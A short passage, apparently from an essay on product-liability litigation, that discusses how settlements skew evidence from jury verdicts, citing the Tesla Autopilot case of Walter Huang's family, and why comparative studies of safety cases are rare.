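Settlements also skew the evidence from verdicts. If companies tend to settle when their records are worst, verdicts understate how much bad records hurt defendants. Tesla, for example, settled with Walter Huang's family before a jury could see its former president's email about Autopilot. Plaintiffs' lawyers, however, have an incentive to take the cases with the most shocking documents to trial, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

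A better study would compare similar companies with different documentation practices, including some that nobody sued. Habli and colleagues explain that such studies of safety cases are rare because few safety cases are public, companies can't easily share their data, and managers are unlikely to pay for two versions of the same safety work so that researchers can compare them.
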